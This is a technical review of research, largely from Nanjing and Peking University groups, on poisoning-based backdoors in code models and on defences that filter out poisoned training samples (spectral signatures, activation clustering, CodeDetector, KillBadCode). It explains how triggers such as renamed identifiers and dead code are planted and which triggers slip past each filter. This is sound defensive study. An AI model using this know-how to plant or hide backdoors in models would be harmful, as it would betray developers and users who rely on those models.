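# Detecting and removing backdoors in code models: defences from Chinese software-engineering groups

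## What a backdoor in a code model is and where a defender can intervene

A code model is a neural network trained on source code. Programmers use code models to find defects, search for existing functions, repair bugs and write new programs. The models learn from large collections of code, much of it from public repositories that anyone can add to. A backdoor in such a model is a learned link between a hidden pattern in the input, called the trigger, and an output that an attacker chose. The model behaves normally on ordinary code, but when the code contains the trigger, a defect detector labels a dangerous function safe, or a search tool ranks a malicious snippet higher in its results. Much of the published work on finding and removing these backdoors comes from software-engineering groups in China, especially at Peking University and at Nanjing University, whose researchers often work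 with colleagues in Singapore.

### Tasks, datasets and models

Most of the experiments use four tasks, and *CodeXGLUE* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) collected the usual datasets for all four in one benchmark.

In defect detection, the model predicts whether a function contains a flaw that an attacker could exploit. The dataset is Devign, which has 27,318 hand-labelled functions from two open-source C projects, with 21,854 for training and 2,732 each for validation and testing. In clone detection, the model predicts whether two code fragments do the same thing. The pairs come from BigCloneBench and are all in Java. The full training set has 901,028 pairs, but the backdoor papers usually train on a tenth of them (90,102). In code search, the model ranks functions by how well they match a query in English. The Python part of CodeSearchNet has 251,820 training functions, with the opening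 paragraph of each function's documentation used as the query. In code repair, the model rewrites a buggy function as a correct one. Researchers use Bugs2Fix, mostly its subset of short Java functions, which has 46,680 training pairs taken from GitHub commits whose messages mention a fix.

The usual models are CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder. CodeBERT has 125 million parameters, and its developers pretrained it on 2.4 million functions with their documentation, in six programming languages. To build a defect detector, users then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller labelled dataset such as Devign. CodeT5 adds a decoder, so it can write code as well as classify it. In most of the experiments, the poisoned data enters during fine-tuning, and the pretrained model is clean.

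These models are small by current standards. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) still uses CodeXGLUE for its tests, but notes that commercial tools increasingly use larger generative models such as StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder.

### How poisoning plants a backdoor

Most attackers in this literature poison the training data. In the typical case, described in *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models* (Li, Li et al., 2022), an attacker publishes a repository or a doctored copy of a public benchmark, and a practitioner who gathers code from the web includes it in the training set. The attacker controls less than 3% of that set and knows nothing about the model's architecture. A stronger attacker also trains the model and hands it over with the backdoor already inside.

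Both cases come down to one training objective, which Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding*, write as a sum of two averages:

$$L(\theta^*) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,y)\sim X}\,\ell(f_{\theta^*}(s),\,y) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{(s^*,y^*)\sim X^*}\,\ell(f_{\theta^*}(s^*),\,y^*)$$

Here *s* is a piece of code, *y* its correct answer, and *f* the model with weights θ\*. The loss ℓ is cross-entropy, which is small when the model gives a high probability to the listed answer. *X* is the clean data, and *X*\* is the set of poisoned samples, in which *s*\* is code that carries the trigger and *y*\* is the attacker's target output. Minimising the average loss over *X* keeps the model accurate on ordinary code, while minimising it over *X*\* ties the trigger to the target. The two aims hardly conflict because the trigger almost never occurs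 in clean code, so a backdoored model passes ordinary tests.

The formula gives both averages equal weight, which an attacker who runs the training can arrange. If a victim unknowingly trains on the merged data, the poisoned samples count only in proportion to their number. At a poisoning rate of 1%, about 219 of Devign's 21,854 functions would be poisoned. Even a share this small is enough for an attack to work. Li and colleagues poisoned 2% of the data in three tasks, and their attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time on average.

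A trigger in code, unlike one in English text, has to keep the program syntactically valid. When Li and colleagues inserted a stray word at a random position, as attacks on text do, none of the resulting programs passed a syntax check. Attackers on code therefore either rename an identifier (a variable or function), which doesn't change the program's behaviour, or insert dead code, which is a statement that never runs or whose result nothing else uses. Both kinds of trigger may be identical in every poisoned sample or vary between samples.

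A defender can count how often a single odd name recurs across hundreds of samples, but an inserted statement consists of many tokens that are each fairly common, so it is harder to detect by counting. However, people and static-analysis tools notice inserted statements easily, so Sun and colleagues consider renamed identifiers the more serious threat. There are other kinds of trigger too. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) studies triggers made by rewriting code into an equivalent form, some of which involve no identifier.

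### Measuring the attack and the defence

The main yardstick is the attack success rate, or ASR. A tester takes inputs whose correct answer is not the target, adds the trigger, and counts how many of them the model now assigns to the target:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{N_{\text{flipped}}}{N_{\text{non-target}}} \times 100\%$$

For a defect detector, the attacker's target label is normally "not defective", so the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of defective functions that the detector labels "not defective" when they contain the trigger.

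Code search has no fixed set of labels, so researchers measure attacks on it by average normalized rank (ANR). This is the triggered snippet's position in the results as a percentage of the list's length, averaged over all queries. A lower ANR means a stronger attack. Testers usually start with snippets that rank around the middle of the list. If the trigger lifts them to an ANR of 9.11, they rank about tenth among a hundred candidates on average, and search tools commonly show the top ten.

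Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, fine-tuned CodeBERT on clean data and on data with 1% of the samples poisoned. These are their averages over five poisoning strategies:

| Task | Clean model: ordinary score | Clean model: ASR or ANR | Poisoned model: ordinary score | Poisoned model: ASR or ANR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | accuracy 63.50% | ASR 30.82% | accuracy 61.90% | ASR 99.24% |
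| Clone detection | F1 98.71% | ASR 1.61% | F1 98.20% | ASR 100% |
| Code search | MRR 81.46 | ANR 47.22 | MRR 80.22 | ANR 5.03 |
| Code repair | BLEU 78.42 | ASR 0% | BLEU 77.63 | ASR 100% |

(F1 combines precision and recall in one figure. MRR, the mean reciprocal rank, is high when the right function comes near the top. BLEU measures overlap with the reference fix.)

The ordinary scores barely change, so they would not raise suspicion on their own. The table also shows the attack "succeeding" on 30.82% of the defective functions against the clean detector, which was trained without triggers. This happens because the detector is poor. It is right less than two-thirds of the time, and it mistakes many defective functions for sound ones whether or not they contain a trigger.

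ASR for defect detection therefore has a floor well above zero. A defence that lowers a poisoned CodeBERT detector's ASR from 99% to about 33% has removed nearly all of the backdoor. Clone detection and repair hardly have this problem, because a clean clone detector makes few mistakes and a clean repair model never produces the attacker's chosen program. In code search, the equivalent baseline is the clean model's ANR of about 47.

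A clean model's ASR depends on the direction of its errors, not just on its accuracy. With StarCoder-1B, a generative model of about a billion parameters, Sun and colleagues measured an accuracy of 61.97%, close to CodeBERT's, but a clean ASR of 57.79%. The model evidently tends to label functions as sound. The ASR also depends on the trigger, and for clean CodeBERT it ranged from 21.35% with one type of inserted dead code to 46.29% with a renamed variable. A fair comparison therefore needs a clean model of the same type, tested with the same trigger.

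An attack success rate (ASR) far below that of a clean model is also somewhat suspicious. EliBadCode, which reconstructs the trigger and trains the model to ignore it, leaves several defect detectors with an ASR under 3% at accuracies of about 62%. A clean detector with that accuracy would miss many more of the triggered functions. The further training has probably taught the model to treat the trigger as a sign of a defect, which is harmless in practice but does not restore the clean model.

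Papers also calculate attack success rate (ASR) differently. Li and colleagues take the samples that the poisoned model predicts as defective before a trigger is added, then count how many predictions flip once it is. This excludes functions that the model would have misjudged anyway, and so removes most of the ASR that ordinary errors would produce. Calculations that start from the true labels include those functions. An ASR of 10% may therefore mean different things in different papers, especially for defect detection.

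The relevant measures for methods that filter training data are recall, the share of poisoned samples they catch, and the false positive rate (FPR), the share of clean samples they wrongly flag. Even an FPR that looks small can remove many clean samples, because they far outnumber the poisoned ones. If 1% of Devign is poisoned, it contains about 219 poisoned functions and 21,635 clean ones, so a filter with perfect recall and a 10% FPR discards about ten clean functions for every poisoned one. Whether this does harm depends on how much clean data the defender can spare.

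### Where a defender can intervene

A defender can act on the training data, the training process, the finished model or the code that users submit. *Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists the same four as things a defender may have access to. Few defenders have access to all four, and in practice their access largely determines where they can intervene.

Someone who collects training data has every poisoned sample but does not know the trigger or how many samples contain it. They need to remove the poisoned samples and keep the rest. Li and colleagues' CodeDetector finds poisoned samples using a model trained on the suspect data. KillBadCode looks for tokens that make code less predictable, and also needs a small amount of clean code in the same programming language. Filtering prevents the backdoor from forming, but does not help someone who downloads a model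 that somebody else trained.

A defender who runs the training may be able to change the procedure so that the model does not learn the link between the trigger and the attacker's chosen output, without having to identify the poisoned samples. The main example for code is DeCE, a modified loss function from *Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss* (2024). An organisation that hires a contractor to train its model cannot apply this defence itself, because it does not control the training run.

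That organisation receives a finished model, as does anyone who downloads one from a public site such as Hugging Face, and neither has access to any poisoned data. Sun and colleagues designed EliBadCode for this case. They assume that the defender has full access to the weights and a few clean samples, but doesn't know the trigger or the target. This defender must also determine whether the model has a backdoor at all.

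Checking incoming code while the model is in use demands the least of a defender, and some methods need only the ability to query the model. The survey *Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes one called OSEQL, which deletes one line of the input at a time and looks for a deletion that causes an unusually large change in the prediction. It located the trigger in more than 90% of poisoned inputs, across five models, and leaves the final judgement to a person. CodePurify also replaces the suspicious part of the input. As Sun and colleagues point out in the EliBadCode paper, all such checks leave the backdoor in the model, and the defender cannot learn that it exists until an input with the trigger arrives.

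Researchers have not studied these positions equally. *SoK* (2025) reviews backdoor defences for all kinds of neural network. Nearly 60% of the methods it covers work on finished models or their inputs, 33% work on the training process, and less than 5% either filter the data before training or are hybrids. Early work on code models put more emphasis on filtering, with two of the four defence papers that Chen and colleagues found up to August 2024 filtering the training data. Filtering suits a team that fine-tunes a trusted base model on data it has gathered itself, but it does not protect against a base model that was already poisoned. Chen and colleagues' survey describes one such attack, in which a backdoor planted during pretraining stays active after the model is fine-tuned for other tasks.

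### The research groups

The same survey found 16 papers on backdoor attacks against code models and four on defences. One of the four, from 2022, adapted an existing statistical test for poisoned data to code. CodeDetector appeared the same year, from a team at Peking University with one co-author at Zhejiang University and one at Huawei.

Much of what followed comes from the State Key Laboratory for Novel Software Technology at Nanjing University and from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Both institutions contributed to EliBadCode (2024), KillBadCode (2025) and the survey itself, and the 2026 study by Chen and colleagues also has authors at Soochow and Tsinghua universities. Weisong Sun, Yuchen Chen and Chunrong Fang co-wrote all four papers, so the papers do not come from separate teams. KillBadCode lists Sun at both Nanyang and Nanjing.

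The Peking group has also built an attack, CodePoisoner, and the Nanjing group has built one called BadCode. Three of the five poisoning strategies used to test KillBadCode come from these two attacks.

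## Finding poisoned samples through a model trained on the suspect data

With the oldest filters for poisoned code, the defender trains a throwaway model on the suspect data, which gives the model the backdoor, and then examines it for signs of which samples were responsible. The defender removes those samples and trains the real model on the rest. Two such methods, spectral signatures and activation clustering, come from research on image and text classifiers. The Peking University team developed a third, CodeDetector, specifically for code.

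### Spectral signatures

Before a neural network gives an answer, it turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation. In a backdoored classifier the trigger alone is enough to settle the answer, so training pushes the network to register it strongly. Triggered samples then have representations that differ from those of ordinary samples with the same label. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, built a filter on this difference:

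1. Train the model on all the data, and record each sample's representation *r* from one of the last layers.
2. For each label, subtract the average representation from every sample's.
3. Stack the results as the rows of a matrix and apply singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that finds the directions in which the rows vary most. Keep the top direction, *v*.
4. Give each sample an outlier score, which is large if the sample lies far from the average along *v*:

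$$s_i = \big((r_i - \bar{r})\cdot v\big)^2$$

5. Remove the samples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the defender thinks an attacker could have poisoned, and retrain from scratch.

This works because the poisoned samples all deviate in the same way, and so stretch the data in one direction. Tran and colleagues proved that the score separates the two groups if their averages are far enough apart:

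$$\lVert \mu_{\text{clean}} - \mu_{\text{poisoned}} \rVert^2 \;\ge\; \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

Here σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share of the samples with that label. To meet the condition, the averages must be about 8 standard deviations apart if ε is 10%, and about 24 if it is 1%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the filter may still work with a smaller gap, but the formula shows why rare poison is harder to find.

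Tran and colleagues added 500 poisoned images to one label of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images per label. In their main set of attacks, the filter missed at most seven of the 500, and after retraining the trigger worked barely more often than it did on a clean model.

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, applied the method to models of code that predict a function's name from its body. They found that one direction was often not enough, probably because an inserted statement changes the code in several ways at once, whereas the image triggers were single pixels or small shapes. They therefore scored samples along the top *k* directions together and chose *k* = 10, which became the usual setting in later work.

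The choice of representation mattered even more. One model reads code as a sequence of tokens. With 1% of the Java data poisoned by a fixed statement, the filter caught 99.6% of the poisoned samples when it used the output of the model's encoder, and none when it used the vectors from the model's attention mechanism. Under the same attack on a second model, which reads paths through the program's syntax tree, the filter caught none with the encoder output and 64.5% with the attention vectors. Even catching 64.5% was of little use, because the retrained model still produced the attacker's output on 88.6% of triggered inputs.

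### Activation clustering

Activation clustering starts from the same kind of data but sorts the samples into groups instead of scoring them. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that a backdoored model gives poisoned and ordinary samples the same label for different reasons, and that the difference should show in the last hidden layer. Their method records that layer's activations for every training sample, groups the samples by label, and reduces each sample's activations to about ten numbers. The k-means algorithm then divides the samples within each label into two clusters.

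K-means always returns two clusters, even for clean data, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. The test that needs the least computation compares the clusters' sizes. In the original experiments, samples with a clean label split roughly in half, at worst 70/30, while samples with a poisoned label split into a large clean cluster and a small poisoned one. A second test uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. The most reliable test, which also needed the most computation, was to retrain the model without the suspect cluster and use the new model to classify the removed samples. If it mostly gives them some other label, they were probably mislabelled on purpose.

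This method separated poisoned from clean samples almost perfectly on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. However, these tests used high poisoning rates, from 10% to 33% of the samples with the target label.

### Results on code

Sun and colleagues tested both methods as baselines for KillBadCode, with CodeBERT as the throwaway model. These are averages over the same five poisoning strategies as before, again at a poisoning rate of 1%:

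| Task | Activation clustering: recall | Activation clustering: FPR | Spectral signatures: recall | Spectral signatures: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 27.24% | 26.17% | 26.11% | 13.15% |
| Clone detection | 22.80% | 34.05% | 1.04% | 3.09% |
| Code search | 16.79% | 26.75% | 7.42% | 8.89% |
| Code repair | 55.04% | 31.11% | 1.11% | 3.16% |

A filter that discarded samples at random would have a recall equal to its false positive rate (FPR). Activation clustering did no better than chance on defect detection, where it caught about 60 of the 219 poisoned functions and discarded about 5,660 clean ones. Spectral signatures did twice as well as chance on defect detection and worse than chance on the other three tasks.

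The paper also lists precision, the share of flagged samples that are really poisoned, but these figures look too favourable. For activation clustering against one strategy, it reports a precision of 77.14%, a recall of 30.71% and an FPR of 9.06%. With 1% of the data poisoned, that recall and FPR imply a precision of about 3%. The reported precision roughly fits a dataset with equal numbers of poisoned and clean samples.

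Activation clustering partly succeeded in code repair, though the averages don't show it. It caught more than 98% of the poisoned samples for two of the five strategies, but only 14% to 33% for the other three. It discarded about 30% of the clean data in every case, and a defender could not tell whether it had caught most of the poisoned samples.

Sun and colleagues attribute the failure to the complexity of code and to the fact that code consists of discrete tokens, while images are continuous. That can't be the whole explanation, because both methods have also failed on images. In the tests in *PiDAn* (2022), spectral signatures removed less than half of the poisoned samples from one image dataset and less than 30% from another. Activation clustering failed because poisoned and clean labels both had silhouette scores between 0.08 and 0.14. The low poisoning rate in the code experiments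 probably matters too, since at least 5% of a label's samples were poisoned in the experiments where the methods originally succeeded.

### How much depends on the settings

The usual setting for spectral signatures comes from 2020 work on models that are now obsolete. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the method's poor record is due to that setting. The team is from North Carolina State University, the Singapore University of Technology and Design and the University of Melbourne, and is separate from the Chinese groups whose defences are the main subject here.

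Their task was to summarise Python functions in English. They varied the number of directions *k* from 1 to 50, took representations from either CodeBERT or CodeT5, and removed either 10% or 15% of the training data. That gave 28 settings, which they tested against three kinds of trigger at three poisoning rates. Two of the triggers were inserted statements, one fixed and one drawn at random from a grammar. The third varied with the surrounding code. For each combination they retrained the model on the filtered data and measured the attack success rate (ASR) again.

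At a poisoning rate of 1%, both the usual setting and the best one reduced the ASR to 0% for all three triggers. At higher rates the two often diverged:

| Trigger | Poisoning rate | ASR, usual setting | ASR, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed statement | 5% | 98.25% | 28.07% |
| Fixed statement | 10% | 100% | 42.11% |
| Random statement | 5% | 100% | 4.29% |
| Random statement | 10% | 100% | 99.02% |
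| Varies with the code | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Varies with the code | 10% | 38.95% | 13.68% |

Le and colleagues count the usual setting as suboptimal in six of the nine scenarios and report an average improvement of 41.67 percentage points. One of the six is a tie at 0%. In the other five, where the setting changed the attack success rate, the average improvement is 50 points.

The settings explain much of the failure, but a defender can't simply adopt the best one, because the researchers found it by retraining the model for every setting and testing it with the attacker's own trigger. Their rule of thumb is to use many directions when the poisoning rate is low and few when it is high. The first half has strong support, since at 1% poisoning the ASR averaged 10.80% with ten or more directions and 97.80% with fewer. Support for the second half is weak, because at 5% and 10% the two groups of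 settings differed by less than the margin of error.

The rule also requires the defender to know roughly how much of the data is poisoned. Le and colleagues suggest using a suspiciously high test score as a clue, because a heavily poisoned model will score well on test data from the same poisoned source. In their experiments, 10% poisoning raised the BLEU score on such a test set from 17.69 to about 26.

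The good results at 1% poisoning came from removing 10% of the data, which discarded at least nine clean samples for every poisoned one. They are also hard to reconcile with those of Sun and colleagues, who used the same Python dataset and two of the same kinds of trigger for code search, but caught only about 7% of the poisoned samples. The difference may be due to the two teams training their models for different tasks. The success at 1% also did not carry over to a newer model. When Le and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder, a generative model with 1.5 billion parameters, and raised *k* from 10 to 50, the ASR fell from 100% to 50% for the random statement but stayed at 100% for the fixed one.

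Their study also casts doubt on recall as a measure of these filters. Across all settings, recall had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with the defence's success, and at poisoning rates of 5% and 10% the correlation was close to zero. For the share of the remaining data that is clean, the correlation was 0.76. One likely reason is that recall goes up whenever a filter discards more samples, even at random, while the clean share rises only if the filter does better than chance. Both measures require knowing which samples are poisoned, so they help researchers compare filters but not defenders choose one.

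### CodeDetector

Spectral signatures and activation clustering both classify whole samples. Li and colleagues instead designed CodeDetector to find the trigger, then discard every sample that contains it.

They first train an ordinary model on the suspect data and apply integrated gradients, a technique for explaining a model's output. It gradually turns a blank input into the real one and adds up how strongly the output responds to each token along the way. Tokens with a normalised score above 0.5 count as important. Many of these are harmless, since a model has good reasons to rely on some tokens, so the next step tests each of them. Li and colleagues insert the token into every sample of a test set and compare the model's performance, *p*ᵢ, with its original performance, *p*. They treat the token as part of a trigger if

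$$\frac{p - p_i}{p} \ge t$$

with the threshold *t* set at 0.3, where the method did best on validation data. If no token reaches the threshold, they declare the dataset clean.

In its developers' own tests, with 2% of the data poisoned, CodeDetector caught every poisoned sample for four of the five kinds of trigger. Precision was 99.5% for a stray word, 89.4% for renamed identifiers, 86.6% for constants rewritten as expressions and 73.5% for dead code. Even for dead code, it wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the clean samples. ONION, a defence for English text that flags words whose removal makes a passage more predictable, caught between 10.5% and 72% of the poisoned samples, with a precision below 3%. CodeDetector took 68 minutes to check the code-repair dataset, while ONION took more than four hours.

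On the fifth kind of trigger, CodeDetector's recall fell to 40.8% and its precision to 37.7%. A language model writes a different trigger snippet for each poisoned sample, so no single token marks them all.

The threshold is also a problem for weak models. For a defect detector with 63% accuracy, CodeDetector would flag a token only if it lowered the accuracy to about 44%. But on a test set split evenly between sound and defective functions, a trigger that made the model classify every function as sound would only lower its accuracy to 50%, so CodeDetector would miss a perfectly effective trigger. Li and colleagues report one result per kind of trigger, not one per task, so we cannot tell from their figures whether this happened.

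A different objection, from Sun and colleagues, is that CodeDetector tests tokens one at a time, while a trigger may consist of many. They trained a clone detector on data poisoned with randomly generated dead code, then inserted the trigger's tokens separately. The most damaging token lowered the F1 score by only 0.01, far below the threshold, whereas inserting the complete statement made the model useless. They also tried adjusting the threshold for several datasets, without much success.

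This can be reconciled with Li and colleagues' perfect recall on dead code because the two teams tested different kinds of statement. Li and colleagues' example statement contains an invented name. CodeDetector found two fragments of that name and removed every sample that contained them, which also explains the lower precision. A statement assembled at random from common tokens has no such distinctive part. CodeDetector can therefore find a long trigger if one piece of it alone activates the backdoor, but will probably miss it otherwise.

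It is difficult to say how well CodeDetector works beyond its developers' own tests. Sun and colleagues write that its code is not open-source, whereas Li and colleagues describe it as publicly available and give a GitHub address. Sun and colleagues wrote their own version from the published description and found that it performed poorly. They emailed the developers for help but got no reply. Since nobody had verified their version, they left its results out of the paper and put them in an online repository. They still claim in the abstract that KillBadCode significantly outperforms four baselines, including CodeDetector, but the paper gives comparative figures only for the other three.

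## Finding poisoned samples by how unnatural the code looks

Unlike spectral signatures, activation clustering and CodeDetector, KillBadCode does not need a model that has already learned the backdoor. It builds on an older finding that ordinary code is highly predictable. The defender trains a very simple language model on a small amount of clean code, then looks for tokens in the suspect data that this model predicts badly. Its developers presented it at the 2025 International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE).

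### Naturalness and cross-entropy

In *On the Naturalness of Software* (2012), Hindle and colleagues argued that programming languages allow very complex programs, but the programs people actually write are mostly simple and repetitive, so a statistical model can predict them. This predictability is called naturalness. For example, a programmer who sees the start of a standard counting loop can usually guess the rest.

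A language model measures it by giving a probability to a sequence of tokens. By the chain rule, this is the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on:

$$p(t_1 t_2 \dots t_N) = p(t_1)\,p(t_2 \mid t_1)\,p(t_3 \mid t_1 t_2)\cdots p(t_N \mid t_1 \dots t_{N-1})$$

An *n*-gram model simplifies this by assuming that each token depends only on the *n* − 1 tokens before it. A 4-gram model therefore looks back three tokens, and it gets its probabilities by counting sequences in the training code:

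$$p(t_4 \mid t_1 t_2 t_3) = \frac{\text{count}(t_1 t_2 t_3 t_4)}{\text{count}(t_1 t_2 t_3)}$$

Many valid sequences never occur in the training code, so plain counting would give them a probability of zero. Smoothing corrects this by reserving a little probability for unseen sequences. Their probability is still very low, and KillBadCode relies on this.

Cross-entropy turns the probabilities into an average per token:

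$$H(s) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 p(t_i \mid t_{i-3}\, t_{i-2}\, t_{i-1})$$

A low *H* means the code is natural. Perplexity is the same measure on a different scale, 2 to the power *H*. At 2 bits per token the perplexity is 4, so the model's uncertainty is on average the same as in a choice between four equally likely tokens.

Hindle and colleagues compared ten Java projects with two collections of English text. For English, the cross-entropy fell from about 10 bits with single words to just under 8 bits with 10-grams. For Java, it fell below 2 bits in some cases. Most of the improvement came from lengthening the sequences to three or four tokens.

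They also found that much of this regularity is local. A model trained on one Java project always predicted that project's code better than code from other projects. Code is therefore natural or unnatural only relative to the code the model was trained on. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) uses the measure this way, training *n*-gram models on code by human and AI authors and testing how well each predicts the other authors' code.

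Code can also be unnatural without being poisoned. *CodeBERT-nt* (2022) cites evidence that buggy lines are on average less natural than correct ones. Discarding every function with a high cross-entropy would therefore remove many buggy but unpoisoned functions, which a defect detector needs for training.

### ONION and why it fails on code

The first defence to use this kind of score against backdoors was for English text. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, reasoned that most attackers on text insert a word or sentence that does not fit its surroundings. Their method deletes each word of a sentence in turn and measures how much the perplexity falls:

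$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

Here *p*₀ is the perplexity of the whole sentence and *p*ᵢ is its perplexity without word *i*, both calculated with the language model GPT-2. A high score means the sentence reads better without the word. ONION deletes every word that scores above a threshold before passing the sentence to the classifier.

Qi and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University, tested ONION on film reviews, tweets and news articles against five attacks. The attack success rate (ASR) fell by 56 percentage points on average, while accuracy on ordinary text fell by about one point. In one test on film reviews, ONION deleted about three-quarters of the trigger words, but also an average of 0.63 words from each clean sentence, mostly rare words. These mistaken deletions did little harm, because a classifier can usually judge a review with a word missing.

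If the defender uses the scores to discard training samples, one wrongly flagged word is enough to remove a whole sample. About 29% of the clean film-review sentences had at least one flagged word. A function usually has far more tokens than a sentence, so there are more chances for a false alarm.

Sun and colleagues adapted ONION to filter code in this way, replacing GPT-2 with the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama. Depending on the task, it flagged between 63% and 80% of the clean samples but only 25% to 43% of the poisoned ones. Discarding samples at random would have worked better. They used a threshold of zero, which they describe as ONION's setting, although Qi and colleagues tuned a positive threshold on validation data. A higher threshold would have spared some clean samples but caught even fewer poisoned ones.

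Normal tokens also often score higher than the trigger, and moving the threshold can't change that order. In one short C function where the trigger was an inserted dead statement, the ordinary tokens `static` and `uint8_t` scored above zero, while every token of the trigger scored below zero. This is probably because the tokens of a statement predict one another, so deleting only one leaves a broken statement that is less natural than the complete one.

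Qi and colleagues used ONION to delete odd words from training data. This lowered the attack success rate (ASR) on the language model BERT by 87 points when the trigger was a rare word, but by only 3 points when it was an inserted sentence, because the words ONION left behind still worked as a trigger.

### How KillBadCode works

Before designing a filter, Sun and colleagues checked whether triggers make code less natural. They trained an *n*-gram model on clean functions from Devign, inserted triggers into these functions and compared the perplexities. The poisoned versions had higher perplexity overall, and the increase was larger when the trigger was a dead statement than when it was a single token. However, the perplexities overlapped too much for any threshold to separate poisoned functions from clean ones.

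Clean code also contains some dead code, which could cause false alarms. In a small test on 20 clean and 20 poisoned functions, the attacker's dead code raised perplexity by 0.150, while the programmers' own lowered it by 0.267, evidently because programmers write dead code that suits its context.

Since a single function gives too little evidence, KillBadCode adds up the evidence from the whole dataset:

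1. Collect about 2,000 clean snippets in the same programming language as the suspect data. They need no labels. Train a 4-gram model on them.
2. Split every function in the suspect data into tokens and calculate its cross-entropy, *H*(*s*).
3. Delete one token at a time and calculate the cross-entropy again. If it falls, record by how much. Ignore any rise.
4. For each distinct token *t*, add up the recorded falls over the whole dataset:

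$$\Delta(t) = \sum_{s}\;\sum_{i:\,s_i = t} \max\big(0,\; H(s) - H(s_{-i})\big)$$

5. Take the ten tokens with the highest totals as the suspected trigger tokens.
6. Discard every sample that contains at least one of them.

Here *s*₋ᵢ is the function without its *i*th token. Discarding the whole sample avoids ONION's problem with leftover words. It also removes the poisoned function's wrong label. If the defender deleted only the trigger, a defective function would stay in the training data labelled as sound.

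Adding up each token's falls across the whole dataset corrects many of the errors that ONION makes on single functions. In one example, the ordinary token `hex` caused a larger fall than the trigger did, but the trigger's total over the dataset was much higher. An unusual but harmless token tends to be out of place in only a few functions, whereas an attacker has to repeat the trigger in many samples for the model to learn it, which raises the trigger's total.

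Sun and colleagues also published average values for ten tokens. The trigger token had the highest, 0.0490, more than twelve times the 0.0039 for the next token, `L`. `Float` followed at 0.0029 and `Time` at 0.0023. The paper calls these values perplexities, but they are presumably average changes in perplexity, since a perplexity can't be below 1. The last two tokens listed are `name` and `write`. The filter's own list, which ranks tokens by totals, was probably different, because discarding every function that contains such common words would probably remove far more clean data than KillBadCode did in most tests.

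KillBadCode always selects ten tokens as suspected triggers, even if the data is clean, so its output doesn't show whether anyone has poisoned the dataset. CodeDetector can at least report that a dataset is clean. When the trigger is a single token, at least nine of KillBadCode's ten tokens are harmless, but it still removes every function that contains one of them.

### Results on four tasks

The tests covered 20 scenarios, from the same five poisoning strategies and four tasks as before, again with 1% of the samples poisoned. KillBadCode's reported recall was 100% in every one. These are its false positive rates (FPR):

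| Poisoning strategy | Defect detection | Clone detection | Code search | Code repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed token in a name | 3.81% | 2.50% | 1.11% | 0.53% |
| Varying token in a name | 5.18% | 11.98% | 1.38% | 1.44% |
| Fixed dead statement | 3.03% | 2.86% | 3.10% | 1.53% |
| Random dead statement | 14.88% | 12.39% | 4.69% | 2.67% |
| Renamed variable | 23.43% | 15.58% | 20.31% | 3.77% |
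| Average | 10.07% | 9.06% | 6.12% | 1.99% |

The 20 results average about 6.8%. Sun and colleagues give an average FPR of 8.30% in the abstract, but their table does not support this figure. They also call 10.07% the highest FPR, but that is the average for defect detection. The highest single result is 23.43%, for renamed variables in the same task.

They don't explain why the filter discards so much clean data when the attacker renames variables. The tokenizer, which splits code into tokens, probably breaks the attacker's variable name into pieces that also occur in ordinary names. Similar reasoning would explain the high rates for random dead statements. Because these statements all differ, the filter has to select tokens that many of them share, and those tokens are more likely to be common in clean code too.

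KillBadCode is also fast. It took 89 minutes in total (20 for defect detection, 21 for clone detection, 43 for code search and 5 for code repair), compared with about 37.5 hours for spectral signatures, the fastest alternative. Most of the difference comes from training the throwaway model. Training CodeBERT on the code-repair data took more than 24 hours, while the 4-gram model took one second.

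The conference paper did not compare KillBadCode with CodeDetector. In *A Lightweight Defense against Code Poisoning Attacks Based on Code Naturalness*, Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2025) have since reported that their own version of CodeDetector had a recall of 0% in three of the tasks and at most 3.33% in code repair. These figures are doubtful. CodeDetector's range of false positive rates in code search, 1.11% to 20.31%, is identical to KillBadCode's, and its recall range in code repair is identical to that of spectral signatures. A recall of 0% for every renaming strategy is also hard to reconcile with the perfect recall that CodeDetector's developers reported for renamed identifiers. The figures may have been mixed up, so they are not good evidence that CodeDetector fails completely.

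### How many clean samples the filter discards

If π is the poisoned share of the data, *r* the recall and *f* the FPR, then the filter's precision is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

In the defect-detection scenario with a fixed token in a name, KillBadCode catches all of the roughly 219 poisoned functions and wrongly flags 3.81% of the 21,635 clean ones, or about 824. This gives a precision of about 21%, but Sun and colleagues report 96.42%. They do not give these counts, which follow from their recall and false positive rate.

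Like the precision they report for activation clustering, this figure would roughly fit a dataset split evenly between poisoned and clean samples, for which the formula gives 96.3%. The same discrepancy appears in other scenarios:

| Scenario | FPR | Reported precision | Precision at 1% poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code repair, fixed token in a name | 0.53% | 100% | 66% |
| Code search, fixed token in a name | 1.11% | 99.11% | 48% |
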